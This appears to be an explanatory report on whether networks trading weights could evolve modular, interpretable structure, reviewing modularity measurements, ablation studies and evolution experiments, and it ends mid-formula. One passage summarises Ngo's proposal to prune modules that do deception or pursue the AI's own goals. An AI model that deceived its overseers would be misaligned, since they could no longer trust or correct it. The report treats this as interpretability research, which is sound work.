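# Could selection pressure make neural networks modular and legible enough to interpret?

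## What is the argument, and what must be true for it to work?

An artificial neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends on a large set of numbers, called weights or parameters. Each unit, or neuron, multiplies each number it receives from other units by a weight, adds up the results and passes the sum through a simple fixed function. A training process finds the weights, so the program works without anyone having planned how. Interpretability researchers try to work out how such a program does what it does. This report examines a speculative idea for making that easier. If networks had to keep passing pieces of themselves to one another, the survivors might be the ones made of separate, labelled pieces, which people could then study one at a time.

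Most training uses gradient descent. The programmer picks a loss, a number that measures how badly the network does on a set of examples. The computer works out whether slightly increasing each weight would raise or lower the loss, moves each weight a small step in the direction that lowers it, and repeats this many times. In symbols, w becomes w − η∇L(w), where w stands for all the weights, L for the loss, ∇L for the list of its slopes and η for the size of the step. If a neat arrangement of weights and a tangled one give the same loss, the loss itself doesn't favour the neat one. Researchers can supply a preference by adding a penalty, which they call regularisation, so that training minimises L(w) + λR(w). Here R might count the nonzero weights, and λ sets the strength of the penalty.

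Unlike gradient descent, selection doesn't need a gradient. It scores a population of variants, copies the better ones with small random changes and discards the rest. A selection pressure is any feature of the environment or the training process that gives some variants a better chance than others of surviving and leaving copies. The two methods are easy to combine, with gradient descent training each agent during its lifetime and selection acting between agents. Selection can also act on properties that appear only when agents interact, such as how easily a neighbour can take over part of a network's weights.

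Filan (2023), introducing a podcast interview with the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda, asked how good people are at understanding "the internal computation of advanced machine learning models" and whether they can hope to get better at it. Dividing a network into separate parts might help by leaving fewer connections and interactions to study. Two neighbouring layers of 1,000 neurons each have a million weights between them if every neuron in one feeds every neuron in the other. If each layer is split into ten groups of 100, and each group connects only to its counterpart, 100,000 weights remain. The number of experiments falls by a larger factor. To learn what ten components do by switching each on or off, a researcher has 1,024 combinations to try if any component may interact with any other, but only 20 settings if the components work independently. Real networks will not divide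 so cleanly, and weak links between parts still matter.

A module can be defined by its wiring or by its function. In the first sense, it is a group of neurons with dense connections to each other and few to the rest of the network. The degree to which a network divides into such groups is its structural modularity. In the second sense, a module is a group that does one identifiable job that other groups do not do, which is functional specialisation. A person who wants to understand a network mostly cares about function, but wiring is easier to measure.

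### A comment about something else

The idea appeared in 2022, in a comment on an Effective Altruism Forum post. *On Deference and Yudkowsky’s AI Risk Estimates* argues that people should not give Eliezer Yudkowsky's forecasts of catastrophe from AI more weight than those of other smart people who have spent a long time on the question. A commenter called DirectedEvolution discussed whether machine learning was heading towards general intelligence, and judged it using an existing scale called Gradations of Agency. A creature at the second level learns from its own rewards. For example, it runs from red things because running towards them went badly. At the third level, it also learns from others by identifying the successful ones and imitating them. DirectedEvolution put all of machine learning at the second level, because systems "aren't identifying other successful ML models and imitating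 them".

One reply disputed the facts, recalling networks that had already learned to watch and copy other actors in a simulated world. In the reply containing the modularity idea, the commenter thought the third rung sounded like ordinary transfer learning, which was common by 2017 and in which a network starts from weights another network has learned instead of random ones. The commenter said someone could use fifteen lines of Python to "shop" among sets of trained weights and see how each performed. Training this way was often about a thousand times faster than from a random start, the commenter said, without giving a source. Agents in a simulation could do the same to each other, taking a neighbour's weights or layers when they got stuck or entered a new environment, much as some species switch to sexual reproduction, and so trade genetic material, when conditions are harsh. The commenter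 thought this would only make training faster, not make anything more of an agent.

The commenter then tentatively connected this to interpretability. If the networks were "modular+categorized or legible to the agents", the agents would swap weights faster and more effectively. Selection might therefore produce legibility in an environment where agents had little capacity to store weights or data and had to share weights constantly. The commenter pictured whole teams of agents surviving and multiplying because their shared architecture let them pass weights fluently, and suggested adding "some sort of regularization or something" to keep the means of transmission from becoming "crazy baroque".

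The entire argument is a few sentences long, with no experiment and no definition of legibility behind it. Its author was "90% sure this is a shower thought", and that description seems fair. But its steps are claims about how networks behave, so people can test them. Researchers with other goals have already tested some of them, for instance by evolving small simulated networks and checking whether modules formed. Nobody appears to have run the whole arrangement as an experiment.

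The commenter also combines properties that can occur separately. A network can be modular without being categorised if it has clean parts but nothing marks which part does what. A network that is "legible to the agents" might not be legible to a person reading the weights. The comment doesn't explain why the first kind of legibility would lead to the second, and interpretability depends on that step.

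### Why anyone would want modules to emerge

In 2021, the AI safety researcher Richard Ngo argued that modules matter in "Emergent modularity and safety", a post in his sequence *Shaping safer goals*. He began with the brain, where neuroscientists have tied language, memory consolidation and emotional responses to particular regions. Knowing which region handles a skill does not always reveal much about how the skill works, but it makes further research much easier, and Ngo expected something similar to hold for artificial networks.

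One reader objected to the analogy because researchers can read every weight in an artificial network and compute its gradients, which nobody can do with a brain, so understanding need not proceed in the same way. Another reader added that networks may well resemble brains more than they resemble other kinds of machine learning model and still require quite different methods of study. Ngo softened the opening of the post in response but said he still believed the stronger version. The objection does little to weaken the case for modules, since better access to the weights should make any modules easier to find.

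Ngo distinguished two kinds of modularity. In architectural modularity, designers build a system from several networks and train them on different objectives. In emergent modularity, a single network develops modules during training. He was more interested in the emergent kind, which he said requires that the weights give rise to a modular structure and that the modules correspond to particular functions. The first condition is structural modularity and the second is functional specialisation, and Ngo described the evidence that they occur together as mixed. Unlike some philosophers of mind, he did not require modules to be sealed off from one another's information. A module could be as large as a visual system or as small as a cluster of neurons with one narrow task.

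Ngo wanted to delete some of the modules. Suppose researchers know which kinds of thinking they want an AI system to avoid, such as deception or the pursuit of its own goals. If a module does that kind of thinking, they could find it and set its weights to zero, which he called module pruning. This would also make the network worse at other things, so they would then train it further, hoping to restore the wanted abilities without bringing back the unwanted module. Ngo thought this a much more achievable aim for interpretability than identifying a network's specific thoughts. He thought pruning would be most valuable where developers have poor control over what a network learns early in training. For example, nobody can remove all the offensive material from a large body of internet text, so a language model trained on it learns to repeat some. Researchers might instead find the neurons that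 encode the material, set them to zero and continue training on cleaner text. He expected the same principle to apply more straightforwardly to agents that had become aggressive or deceptive while training alongside other agents. He also raised the possibility of deliberately training agents to misbehave in limited ways, so that the misbehaviour would be concentrated in a module that researchers could then remove.

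Ngo described all the techniques in *Shaping safer goals* as "speculative brainstorming". Pruning works only if the bad module does little else and further training doesn't rebuild it. It requires nearly the same property as the commenter's swapping, namely that a part can be removed from a network without wrecking it. A population that constantly traded parts would keep testing for that property. But agents would trade skills that are useful to their neighbours, and nothing in the arrangement pushes deception into a separate module. Deception could just as well settle in whatever part of the network decides which skill to use and when, and agents might never trade that part.

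### Five premises and an imaginary population

For the commenter's conclusion to follow, five things have to hold.

1. Networks can usefully exchange parts of their weights.
2. Scarce storage favours networks with separate parts.
3. The advantage of easy exchange outweighs what it costs a network to have separate parts.
4. Regularisation can keep the exchange itself simple.
5. Parts that agents can use are parts that people can understand.

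A chain of premises like this is weaker than it seems on a quick read. If each of the five had a 70% chance of being true and they were independent, the chance that all five are true would be about 17%. They are probably not independent, and the argument could still work if some were false, so the figure is only a caution. Developers could also do without the middle premises by building the modules in themselves, which is Ngo's architectural modularity and wouldn't require selection.

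An invented population helps show what each premise requires. A thousand agents live in a simulated world with twenty kinds of problem, from getting through mazes to forecasting the weather. Each agent is a network with room for one million weights. Solving any one kind of problem competently takes 250,000 weights, so an agent can hold only four of the twenty skills at once. Agents face different problems as they move around. When an agent meets a problem it can't solve, it can take weights from a neighbour over a channel that carries 250,000 weights a day. Agents that solve more problems leave more copies of themselves, with small random changes.

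Suppose an agent needs the maze skill from its neighbour. If the skill is spread through all of the neighbour's million weights and mixed with three other skills, the agent has to take the entire network, which ties up the channel for four days and erases everything the agent could do before. If the skill sits in its own block of 250,000 weights, the transfer takes one day and erases one old skill. But the block only works on inputs in a certain form, so it will produce nonsense in a host that represents the layout of a maze differently. Agents that descend from a recent common ancestor start out with the same internal code, but their codes then drift apart unless the penalty for becoming incompatible with the neighbours is large enough to prevent it. The "shared architecture" in the comment has to keep the codes compatible, and the commenter did not explain how it would arise.

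The labels are useful because they shorten the search. If all skills are equally common, one block in twenty is a maze-solver. An agent that tries unlabelled blocks at random will need about twenty tries to find one, at a day per try, while an agent with reliable labels will need only one try.

Agents keep trading because storage is short. An agent with room for five million weights could collect all twenty skills and never trade again. But shortage rewards compression as well as trading. Suppose every skill includes 100,000 weights that do work all the other skills need too. A network that stores this common part once can hold six skills instead of four, because 100,000 plus six times 150,000 is a million. If every agent has the same common part, agents can still trade blocks, which are now smaller and travel faster. If each lineage has developed its own, a block is useless without the common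 part it developed with. Worse, a network may save space by using the same weights for unrelated skills, which leaves no separate blocks to trade. Scarcity alone could therefore push either way, and the premise needs some reason why the pressure to trade should be stronger than the pressure to compress.

Whether the modular agents win also depends on how often they exchange skills. Suppose separate parts make an agent 3% worse at its daily work, because the parts cannot interact as freely. Let p be the chance that it needs a skill it lacks on a given day, and g the value of getting that skill by a quick exchange, measured in days of work. Modularity is a net advantage if p × g is greater than 0.03. If g is one day, an agent that needs a new skill every ten days comes out ahead (0.1 against 0.03), but one that needs a new skill every fifty days falls behind (0.02 against 0.03). The argument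 therefore depends heavily on the commenter's condition that the agents share weights "constantly and extensively".

The sum also leaves out who gains. A tidy, well-labelled block helps the agent that receives it, while the donor loses the 3% and its rivals get the skill. Selection on individual agents would then favour those that take tidy blocks but make less effort to supply them. The commenter's teams could solve this, since a team whose members share well could outgrow one whose members do not, provided that teams really do survive or die out together. Selection could also act on the blocks themselves, because a block that copies easily ends up in many agents, whatever happens to its first owner. That would strongly favour modules, but the ones that spread best need not be the most useful.

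The argument also requires the agents to exchange blocks in a readable form. Nothing so far stops them from evolving a protocol in which blocks are sent scrambled and the recipient has to run them through a decoding network before using them. Such a protocol could evolve gradually if each complication helped a little at the time. The commenter hoped to prevent this with regularisation, but a penalty has to apply to something an experimenter can measure, usually the number and size of the weights. Penalising those makes messages shorter but may not make them easier to read, and a heavily compressed message is often harder to read than a long one. The penalty also comes from outside the simulated world, so the argument is no longer purely about what selection would produce unaided.

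Suppose all of that goes well, and a researcher finds four labeled blocks inside one of the surviving agents. Even if the labels are arbitrary codes, she can work out which one means "maze" by watching when agents ask for it. She then knows what the block is for, which is all the agents needed to know besides how to plug it in. But she also wants to know how its 250,000 weights produce answers, and what it will do in a maze unlike any the population has met, and she can't learn either from the label. Engineers understand a laptop because people assembled it from smaller parts they already understood. Nobody assembled her blocks that way, and she has no design drawings to consult. She is still better off than with a million tangled weights, roughly as Ngo's neuroscientists are better off with a map of the brain. The last premise is fairly easy to believe if "understand" means knowing where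 to look, but trade among agents gives little reason to expect her to know the mechanism well enough to predict what a block will do.

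## How is modularity measured, and do ordinarily trained networks have it?

How much modularity selection would have to supply depends on how modular networks become when nobody trains them to be. If ordinary training already produced separate parts, nobody would need a population of trading agents to get them. Researchers have several answers, which depend a good deal on what they measured, because testing whether a part is densely wired is different from testing whether it has a distinct job.

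### Scoring the wiring

To test the wiring, researchers treat a network as a graph, with a node for each neuron and a link for each weight. A common way to score a division of such a graph into groups is Newman's modularity, Q, after the physicist Mark Newman:

Q = sum over groups of [L/m − (d/2m)²]

Here m is the number of links in the whole graph, and L is the number with both ends inside the group. A node's degree is the number of links it has, and d is the sum of the degrees of the group's nodes. The first term is the fraction of all links that fall inside the group, and the second is roughly the fraction that would fall there by chance. Cutting every link in half leaves 2m loose ends, d of which belong to the group. If the ends are rejoined at random, a link has both ends in the group with a probability of about (d/2m)².

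Two triangles joined by one link form a network with six nodes and seven links. Each triangle has three internal links, and its nodes' degrees sum to 2 + 2 + 3 = 7, so it contributes 3/7 − (7/14)², or about 0.18. Treating each triangle as a group therefore gives a Q of about 0.36, while putting all six nodes in one group gives 7/7 − 1 = 0.

The normalised cut is the sum, over all groups, of the number of links leaving a group divided by that group's summed degree. For the triangles this is 1/7 + 1/7, or about 0.29. A modular graph has a low cut and a high Q. If we move one end of the joining link into the other triangle's group, leaving groups of two and four nodes, Q drops to 0.12 and the cut rises to 0.70, so this division is worse by both measures.

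If we pick a group at random and then pick one of its link ends at random, the chance that the link leads out of the group is the normalised cut divided by the number of groups. For the triangles, this chance is one in seven.

Links in a neural network differ in strength, so researchers add up the absolute values of the weights instead of counting links. This ignores the weights' signs and the data the network processes. A score also means little on its own, since the search for the best division will find apparent modules in almost any graph. Even six nodes can be divided in 203 ways, and nobody can try every division of thousands of neurons, so researchers use approximations. A common one, spectral clustering, places the nodes in space so that strongly linked ones lie close together, then groups nearby nodes.

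### Trained networks against shuffled ones

Filan, Casper and colleagues (2021), in *Clusterability in Neural Networks*, used shuffling to test whether a network's apparent modularity could be due to chance. They trained small image classifiers, divided each into 12 groups by spectral clustering and computed the normalised cut. Then they made 50 copies of each network with the weights randomly shuffled within each layer, and clustered those too. Each copy has the same weights in each layer as the original, so if the trained network has a lower cut than all 50 copies, the arrangement of its weights must be responsible.

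Their simplest networks had four hidden layers of 256 neurons, with every neuron in one layer connected to every neuron in the next. Some learned to recognise handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset, and others learned to recognise clothing from Fashion-MNIST. After the main training, the researchers pruned the networks, gradually setting 90% of the weights to zero as training continued. They chose pruning because pressure to have few connections may be what makes biological networks modular. In some runs they also used dropout, which switches off random neurons at each training step so that the network can't rely on any single one.

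They repeated the tests on convolutional networks, which slide small filters across an image. Each node in these networks' graphs is the output of one filter. VGG is a standard convolutional design, and CIFAR-10 is a set of small colour photographs. The table gives averages over five networks of each kind.

| Network, from Filan and colleagues | Cut after training | Average cut of shuffled copies | Networks below all 50 copies |
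|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, digits | 10.02 | 10.17 | 5 of 5 |
| The same, pruned | 8.88 | 9.18 | 5 of 5 |
| The same, pruned, with dropout | 8.35 | 9.25 | 5 of 5 |
| The same, pruned, with a penalty on the sum of weight sizes | 10.06 | 2.72 | 0 of 5 |
| Small convolutional, digits, pruned | 10.46 | 10.03 | 0 of 5 |
| VGG, CIFAR-10, pruned | 8.13 | 3.60 | 0 of 5 |
| VGG, CIFAR-10, pruned, with dropout | 6.34 | 7.98 | 5 of 5 |

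The fully connected networks reliably pass the test, and their arrangement does differ from that of their shuffled copies, but most of each group's connection weight still leads to other groups. Dividing the cut by 12 gives the average share of a group's connection weight that leads out of it. This share is 84% for the plain digit network and 85% for its shuffled copies. Pruning lowers it to 74%, and pruning with dropout lowers it to 70%. *Pruned Neural Networks Are Surprisingly Modular* (2020), an earlier version of the work, described its trained networks as "still rather monolithic in an absolute sense". In that version, only one of ten fully connected networks trained on CIFAR-10 without dropout had a lower cut than all its shuffles, and five had a higher cut than all of theirs.

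The small convolutional networks in the table mostly fail, some of them oddly. The penalised digit network, for example, looks far more modular after shuffling than before. This is probably because the penalty leaves few large weights. A few strong links scattered at random can leave small fragments almost cut off from the rest of the network, and the measure counts such fragments as modular. Filan and colleagues saw spuriously low cuts of this kind in some networks and retrained them.

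Larger networks did better. The team compared six published networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, with 100 shuffles each. All six were more clusterable than nearly every shuffle, but the difference could be small. ResNet-50 had a cut of 4.125, while its shuffled copies averaged 4.185. Almost all of its apparent division therefore came from features that shuffling preserves, such as which layers the designers connected.

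Some evidence suggests that learning causes the effect, rather than the mere adjustment of weights. When Filan and colleagues trained fully connected networks on 60,000 images of random noise with random labels, the networks learned nothing, and none was more modular than its shuffled versions. When they cut the set to 3,000 images, networks without dropout memorised the labels, and after pruning all ten were more modular than their shuffled versions. But memorising noise has no obvious subtasks, so the groups in a network that becomes more modular this way need not correspond to anything a person would call a skill.

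Two further experiments used tasks that might encourage a network to divide. In one, each picture showed two digits side by side, and the answer was the last digit of their sum. A sensible way to do this is to process the halves separately and combine the results at the end. Networks trained on this task had cuts further below those of their shuffles than networks trained on pairs of the same digit, though with clothing pictures the raw cut was no lower. The other experiment mixed digit recognition with counting vertical lines, which is closer to the imagined agent with a maze skill and a weather skill. The mixed networks had cuts between those of networks trained on either task alone, so giving a network two kinds of work did not divide its wiring any further. That is disappointing for the argument, but I wouldn't put much weight on it because the line pictures were very artificial.

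### Testing for a job

One test of what the groups do is to switch off a group of neurons (ablation) and see which abilities get worse. Another is to search for the smallest set of weights that can still do a chosen task. A third is to ignore the wiring and group neurons by how similarly they behave.

In *Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks*, Hod, Filan and colleagues (2021) directly connected the two senses of "module" by ablating groups of neurons found by clustering. They clustered by weights in some runs and by correlated activity in others, split the clusters by layer, and compared each group with 19 random groups of the same size from the same layer. They called a group important if removing it hurt accuracy more than removing a random group did, and coherent if its neurons seemed to respond to related things. One check on coherence was to construct an image that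 excited the group as strongly as possible, on the theory that a single image can excite all the neurons only if they respond to similar features.

Unusually many clusters were important, but the typical cluster often wasn't. The main statistic is the average of −log p over all clusters, where p is a cluster's rank among the random groups, expressed as a fraction. A few extreme clusters can raise this average a lot. It should be about 0.98 if clusters are no different from random groups, but it was 1.50 for VGG networks on CIFAR-10, clustered by weights across the whole network. The same networks scored only 0.68 on the team's measure of average effect, where 1 means no difference from a random group. So clustering found a few groups that mattered a lot and many that mattered less than neurons picked at random.

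The clusters were also coherent in that single images excited them, but few had a special connection to particular classes of image. If anything, removing a cluster tended to spread the damage more evenly across classes than removing random neurons did. Hod and colleagues presented the method as a way to screen for groups worth studying more closely, and said it doesn't identify what a group does. That seems about right, since a researcher who had the clusters would still have to do nearly all of the interpretation.

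Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020), in *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, instead started with a subtask and looked for the weights that perform it. They froze a trained network and gave each weight wᵢ a switch bᵢ that could be 0 or 1, so that the network ran on the products wᵢbᵢ. Then they trained only the switches on the subtask, with a penalty for every weight left on. Because gradient descent can't train a value that jumps between 0 and 1, they actually trained the probability that each switch is on. The switches that stay on at the end form a mask, and the weights they leave on are the candidate module.

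A search over so many combinations may find a set of weights that can do the task but that the full network doesn't use for it. To check for this, the team inverted the mask, removing the candidate module and keeping the other weights. If this destroys the subtask and leaves the other subtasks working, the full network did depend on those weights for that subtask.

They tested whether a network uses different weights for different functions, and whether it reuses the same weights when a function comes up twice. For the first test, they trained networks to add or multiply two-digit numbers, wrapping round at 100, with a signal saying which operation to do. The masks for addition and multiplication overlapped in the input and output layers but less in the hidden layers, so there was some specialisation. When given the mask for one operation and the signal for the other, an ordinary feedforward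 network tended to carry out the mask's operation. An LSTM, which processes its input over several steps and keeps a memory, tended to produce invalid answers instead, so its two operations were probably more entangled.

For the second, they had a network compute a + b and c + d, with separate inputs and outputs for each sum. The networks learned two adders, where an engineer would build one and use it twice. In the feedforward network, removing the weights for the first sum reduced accuracy on that sum to 20% but left accuracy on the second at 94%. In the LSTM, accuracy fell to 2% on the first sum and stayed at 100% on the second. The networks learned separate adders even when the researchers presented the sums one at a time, so that one adder could have computed both.

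These adders are clearly separate parts, but they would be hard to trade. Whether two computations shared weights depended more on where their inputs and outputs were than on whether they were the same computation. An agent that received the adder for a + b would need additional routing if its own numbers arrived at other neurons. Csordás and colleagues suggested that routing is hard for ordinary networks to learn because the same weights have to both move information and transform it. A trading population would reward parts that work wherever they are plugged in, which ordinary training seems not to do.

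Csordás and colleagues also reported that convolutional image classifiers contain weights that serve a single class, and that removing them badly damages recognition of that class. Hod's team found almost no link between clusters of neurons and classes in similar networks. The results are compatible because Csordás and colleagues searched for the weights behind a given class, while Hod's team examined the groups that clustering produced. A network could have real parts that clustering its neurons won't find.

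### Two ways to be similar

In the third kind of test, the researcher has to decide what makes two neurons similar. It could be that they respond to the same inputs or that they have the same effect on the output. *Clustering units in neural networks* (Lange, Rolnick and Kording, 2022) calls the first upstream similarity and the second downstream similarity, and checks whether both measures group the neurons in the same way.

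They trained 270 small networks on the MNIST digits, each with two hidden layers of 64 neurons, and kept the 249 that reached at least 80% accuracy. They used eight measures of similarity between neurons, counting variations. The upstream measures included how closely two neurons' activity varied together across images, and the downstream ones included how similarly small changes in the two neurons would change the output. For each measure, they computed the similarity between every pair of neurons in a layer and looked for the division of the layer with the highest Q, treating similarities as link strengths.

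The upstream measures mostly agreed with each other about which neurons belonged together, and so did the downstream measures, but there was little agreement between the two groups. The disagreement was slightly smaller in trained networks than in untrained ones, but still clear.

In these networks, a group of neurons that looks natural from the input side usually doesn't look natural from the output side. I think this matters more for the trading argument than the Q scores do, because a transplanted skill has to fit its host at both ends, so its neurons should belong together on both sides. If they don't, there may be no good place to cut a skill out. The networks were tiny, though, and Lange and colleagues admitted it isn't obvious that recognising digits has a modular solution at all.

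They had also made four predictions before the experiment, and all four were wrong to some degree. The most instructive was that dropout would lower Q by spreading each function over many neurons. Instead, dropout raised Q sharply, while the number of groups barely changed. Neurons within a group became near-copies of each other, presumably so that when dropout switched one off, another could replace it. The team thought this might also explain why dropout lowered the cut in Filan's networks.

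Producing spare copies of neurons increased measured modularity the most in these experiments, but a group of near-identical neurons isn't necessarily a part with its own job. If a training method increases Q, that doesn't by itself show that the network has become easier to understand, because it also matters what the groups consist of.

### Language models

All of that work dates from 2020 to 2022, and most of it concerns image classifiers that are tiny by today's standards. The best recent evidence comes from *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (Han, Andreas and colleagues, 2026). People use distinct brain networks for language, formal reasoning, reasoning about physical objects and reasoning about other minds. The paper tests whether language models, which learn by predicting the next piece of text, divide the same work among different neurons.

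They used six openly available models with 24 to 123 billion parameters, and 46 tasks covering the four domains. Each item came in two nearly identical versions with different right answers. For example, "The keys on the table" should continue with "are", and "The key on the table" with "is". For each neuron they computed the difference in its activity between the two versions, multiplied by the slope that says how much the model's preference for the right answer would change if that neuron's activity changed:

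score = (activity on original − activity on alternative) × slope

A neuron scores highly only if it responds to the relevant difference and also influences the answer. The score is a linear estimate of the effect of replacing the neuron's activity with its value from the other version. Estimating this effect takes much less computation than making the replacement for more than a million neurons, one at a time.

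The team then took the top 0.1% of neurons for each task (1,311 to 2,523 neurons, depending on the model) and measured the overlap between each pair of sets as the number of neurons in both divided by the number in at least one. The overlap averaged 12.9% for tasks from the same domain and 3.0% for tasks from different domains. A clustering program that sorted the tasks into four groups using only these overlaps came close to recovering the four domains.

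An overlap of 12.9% between two sets of equal size means that they share about 23% of their members, so more than three quarters of a task's most important neurons are not among the most important ones for a typical other task in the same domain. Arithmetic and social reasoning use mostly different top neurons, but the 3.0% overlap between domains is still about sixty times the roughly 0.05% expected between two random sets of this size.

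Overlap alone doesn't show that a model has causal modules. It depends on an estimate, and two tasks can share neurons for reasons such as having similar prompts. Seven of the nine physical reasoning tasks use the same template. So while the model worked on one task, Han and colleagues took the top neurons for a different task and replaced their activity with the values those neurons would have had on the alternative version of the problem. Accuracy fell by 25.9 points on average when the two tasks came from the same domain and by 2.5 points when they didn't. Language neurons were the most selective. Replacing their activity lowered accuracy by 20.4 points on other language tasks and by less than half a point on everything else. For social reasoning the losses were 7.9 and 2.0 points, a difference that wasn't statistically significant.

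This is the strongest causal evidence for any models in this section that some neurons matter much more for one domain than for others. But replacing a neuron's activity with its value for the opposite answer pushes the model toward that answer. The team also tried setting the neurons to zero in Qwen2.5-32B, as Ngo's pruning idea would. Performance on tasks in the same domain then fell by 8.5 points for language, 6.2 for formal reasoning, 3.7 for physical reasoning and 1.5 for social reasoning. With the opposite-answer values, the loss for formal reasoning in the same model had been 32.9 points. Most of the model's formal reasoning survived when these neurons were set to zero, which should not have happened if they were its formal reasoning module.

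The separation between domains weakens when more neurons are included. At the top 5%, the average overlap was 14.1% within domains and 10.2% between them, so the ratio fell from more than four to 1.4. Some of that drop is expected when larger sets are drawn from a fixed pool. But the interventions also became less selective. In Qwen2.5-32B, disrupting the top 5% lowered performance by 43.0 points within a domain and 16.6 outside it. I think the results best fit a small number of specialised neurons plus many that the domains share, rather than four modules with few connections between them. The neurons for different domains also mostly sit in the same middle and late layers, and the team did not measure how densely they connect to each other. The result therefore concerns functional specialisation and leaves open whether the networks are structurally modular.

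Han and colleagues tested whether similar wording could explain the pattern. They grouped the tasks by how similar their prompts were, using four measures of similarity, and scored how well each grouping matched the four domains, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is chance. Grouping by neuron overlap scored 0.78, while the best text measure scored 0.39. After they controlled for text similarity, tasks in the same domain still had more neuron overlap, though the effect was much smaller with the measure designed to capture the meaning of whole sentences. Wording probably explains only part of the pattern.

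They also ran the analysis on GPT-2, a much older model with 124 million parameters that could do the language tasks but almost none of the reasoning. It separated language from everything else but hardly separated the three kinds of reasoning from each other. They concluded that the modules develop along with the ability to do the tasks. That may be right, but the method depends on changes of answer to identify neurons, and GPT-2 gave the same answer to both versions of most reasoning problems, so there may have been little to detect.

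If the result holds up, it affects the trading argument in two ways. First, it suggests that training on varied material produces some specialisation without scarce storage or any exchange of weights. Han and colleagues suspect that interference is the cause, because when the same neurons serve several kinds of reasoning, an update that improves one tends to spoil another, but they didn't test this. Second, the result gives no reason to think that the specialised neurons would work in another network. The patterns of overlap between tasks were similar across the six models, but two models could divide up the work in the same way while using completely different internal codes. The six models also date from 2024 and early 2025, so the leading systems of 2026 may be organised differently.

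Some newer language models, called mixture-of-experts models, are built with separate parts. Their designers split certain layers into many smaller networks, called experts, and a learned router sends each piece of text to a few of them. This is done mainly to save computation, since most of the weights are unused at any given moment. The experts are structurally separate, but they don't necessarily have distinct functions, because training a router to predict text well doesn't require it to send all the physics to one expert. Han and colleagues mention work in which AlKhamissi and others deliberately gave experts brain-like specialities and reported that the models kept their reasoning performance and became easier to interpret and steer. That result supports building modules in, which is Ngo's architectural route, more than waiting for them to emerge.

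### Neurons may be the wrong unit

Almost every test of modularity so far sorts neurons into modules. Csordás and colleagues objected to this early on, arguing that neurons can be "mere 'wires'" that carry information while the weights do the computing. Two functions can send signals through the same neurons and still use separate weights.

A toy network shows how badly this can mislead. It receives two signals, s for the maze and t for the weather, and has to pass both to the output unchanged. It has two middle neurons. The first carries s + t and the second carries s − t. To recover the maze signal, the output layer adds the two neurons and halves the result, and to recover the weather signal it subtracts the second from the first and halves that. (Assume the neurons simply add, with no further function applied.)

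Four of the network's eight weights handle the maze signal and the other four handle the weather signal, so a mask trained on the maze task could find its four weights exactly. Neither ablation nor the modularity score Q detects this separation. Switching off either middle neuron makes both outputs wrong, so an ablation test shows no specialisation. Every middle neuron connects to every input and every output, with equal strength within each layer, so no division of the graph has a Q above zero.

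Large networks have a similar problem on a bigger scale because of superposition. A layer can store more features than it has neurons by giving the features overlapping directions. Each neuron then takes part in several unrelated features, so a cluster of neurons also mixes unrelated features.

Masks have a limit too. Suppose the toy network has an extra layer that copies each of the two middle neurons to a successor with a weight of 1. That weight now carries both signals, and since a mask can only keep it or drop it, the maze and the weather can't be separated there. They can be separated by splitting the weight itself. Write the layer as the sum of two sets of weights:

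[1 0; 0 1] = [½ ½; ½ ½] + [½ −½; −½ ½]

where a semicolon starts a new row. Fed with s + t and s − t, the first set on the right produces s and s, and the second produces t and −t. The first is the maze part and the second is the weather part. Each uses every neuron in the layer, and each includes connections that seem to be missing from the network, because ½ and −½ cancel.

Parameter decomposition, which the interpretability researchers Lucius Bushnaq, Dan Braun and Lee Sharkey have helped to develop, tries to find such sums automatically. The components have to add up to the original weights, each should be simple, and the network should need as few of them as possible for any one input. A layer can be written as a sum in endless ways, and the last condition does the most to narrow them down. The split above is a good one only because some inputs concern the maze alone and others the weather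 alone. If the two always came up together, one component could handle both, and the method would not favor separating them.

On this view, the low modularity scores of ordinary networks are weaker evidence against modularity than they seem. A network whose cut is close to those of its shuffled copies might still consist of separate mechanisms that run through the same neurons. Agents could trade such mechanisms by sending a component for the recipient to add to its own weights, but the recipient would have to use the same directions for the same signals. In the toy network, a recipient that carried the maze on one neuron and the weather on the other would get a scrambled mixture of the two.

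## What pressures have made evolved networks modular?

Biologists have long asked a similar question about living things, which have fairly separate parts, such as hearts and livers. Many smaller parts still work after researchers move them. *Evolution of Modularity*, a post by the AI safety researcher John Wentworth, gives the example of protein subunits that keep their function when biologists fuse them to other proteins. But when programmers imitate evolution on a computer, the resulting designs are usually, in Wentworth's words, "a mess". Natural evolution seems to involve some pressure that the simulations leave out. Researchers have tried adding various pressures, mostly to networks of a few dozen neurons, and some of these pressures produce modules.

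### Why selection for performance gives tangles

*An Analytically Solvable Model for Rapid Evolution of Modular Structure* (Kashtan, Mayo and colleagues, 2009) gives two reasons why evolved networks tend not to be modular. Non-modular designs far outnumber modular ones, and they usually score a little better. Even a population that starts with a modular design quickly loses it, because so many possible changes connect different modules that at least one of them almost always improves the score.

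If 100 neurons are divided into ten groups of ten, only 450 of the 4,950 possible pairs lie within a group, so a link added at random has a 91% chance of joining two different groups. Selection keeps the link if it improves the score even slightly, and a score that measures only performance includes nothing to discourage links between groups.

In *The evolutionary origins of modularity*, Clune, Mouret and Lipson (2013) used a search program to find the best-performing network they could at every combination of modularity and wiring cost for a small visual task. Networks with perfect performance appeared throughout the range, including many with high wiring cost and low modularity. Once a population reaches one of these, selection for performance alone does not favor more modular networks.

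### Goals that change one part at a time

The best-known proposal is that modules evolve because the environment keeps changing in a modular way. The biologists Nadav Kashtan and Uri Alon tested it in *Spontaneous evolution of modularity and network motifs* (2005). Kashtan and Alon evolved circuits made of NAND gates, which output 0 if both inputs are 1 and output 1 otherwise. The circuits had to compute

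(x XOR y) AND (w XOR z)

where XOR is true if exactly one of its two inputs is true. When the goal stayed fixed, evolution typically produced a compact tangle, in one example with ten gates. In other runs they replaced the AND with an OR after 20 generations, changed it back after another 20, and so on. A typical circuit from these runs had 11 gates in three modules, one for each XOR and one to combine the results. After each switch, evolution had to rewire only a few connections in the third module.

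Kashtan and Alon called this arrangement modularly varying goals. The goals have to share subproblems, since populations usually had trouble adapting when the goals changed without any common parts. They reported the same effect in small neural networks that took a grid of eight pixels as input and had to detect target patterns on the left and right sides. When the goal alternated between "left and right" and "left or right", the networks evolved a module for each side and a small final part that changed with the goal.

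Evolution was also faster when the goals varied. In later simulations of logic circuits, the speedup grew roughly as the 0.7th power of the time evolution needed under a fixed goal. A problem that takes ten times as long under a fixed goal would therefore take about twice as long under varying goals.

The 2009 paper explains both effects with a model simple enough to solve by hand. A network turns two input numbers into two output numbers using four weights, and its fitness is

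F = constant − ε × (sum of squared weights) − (squared error)

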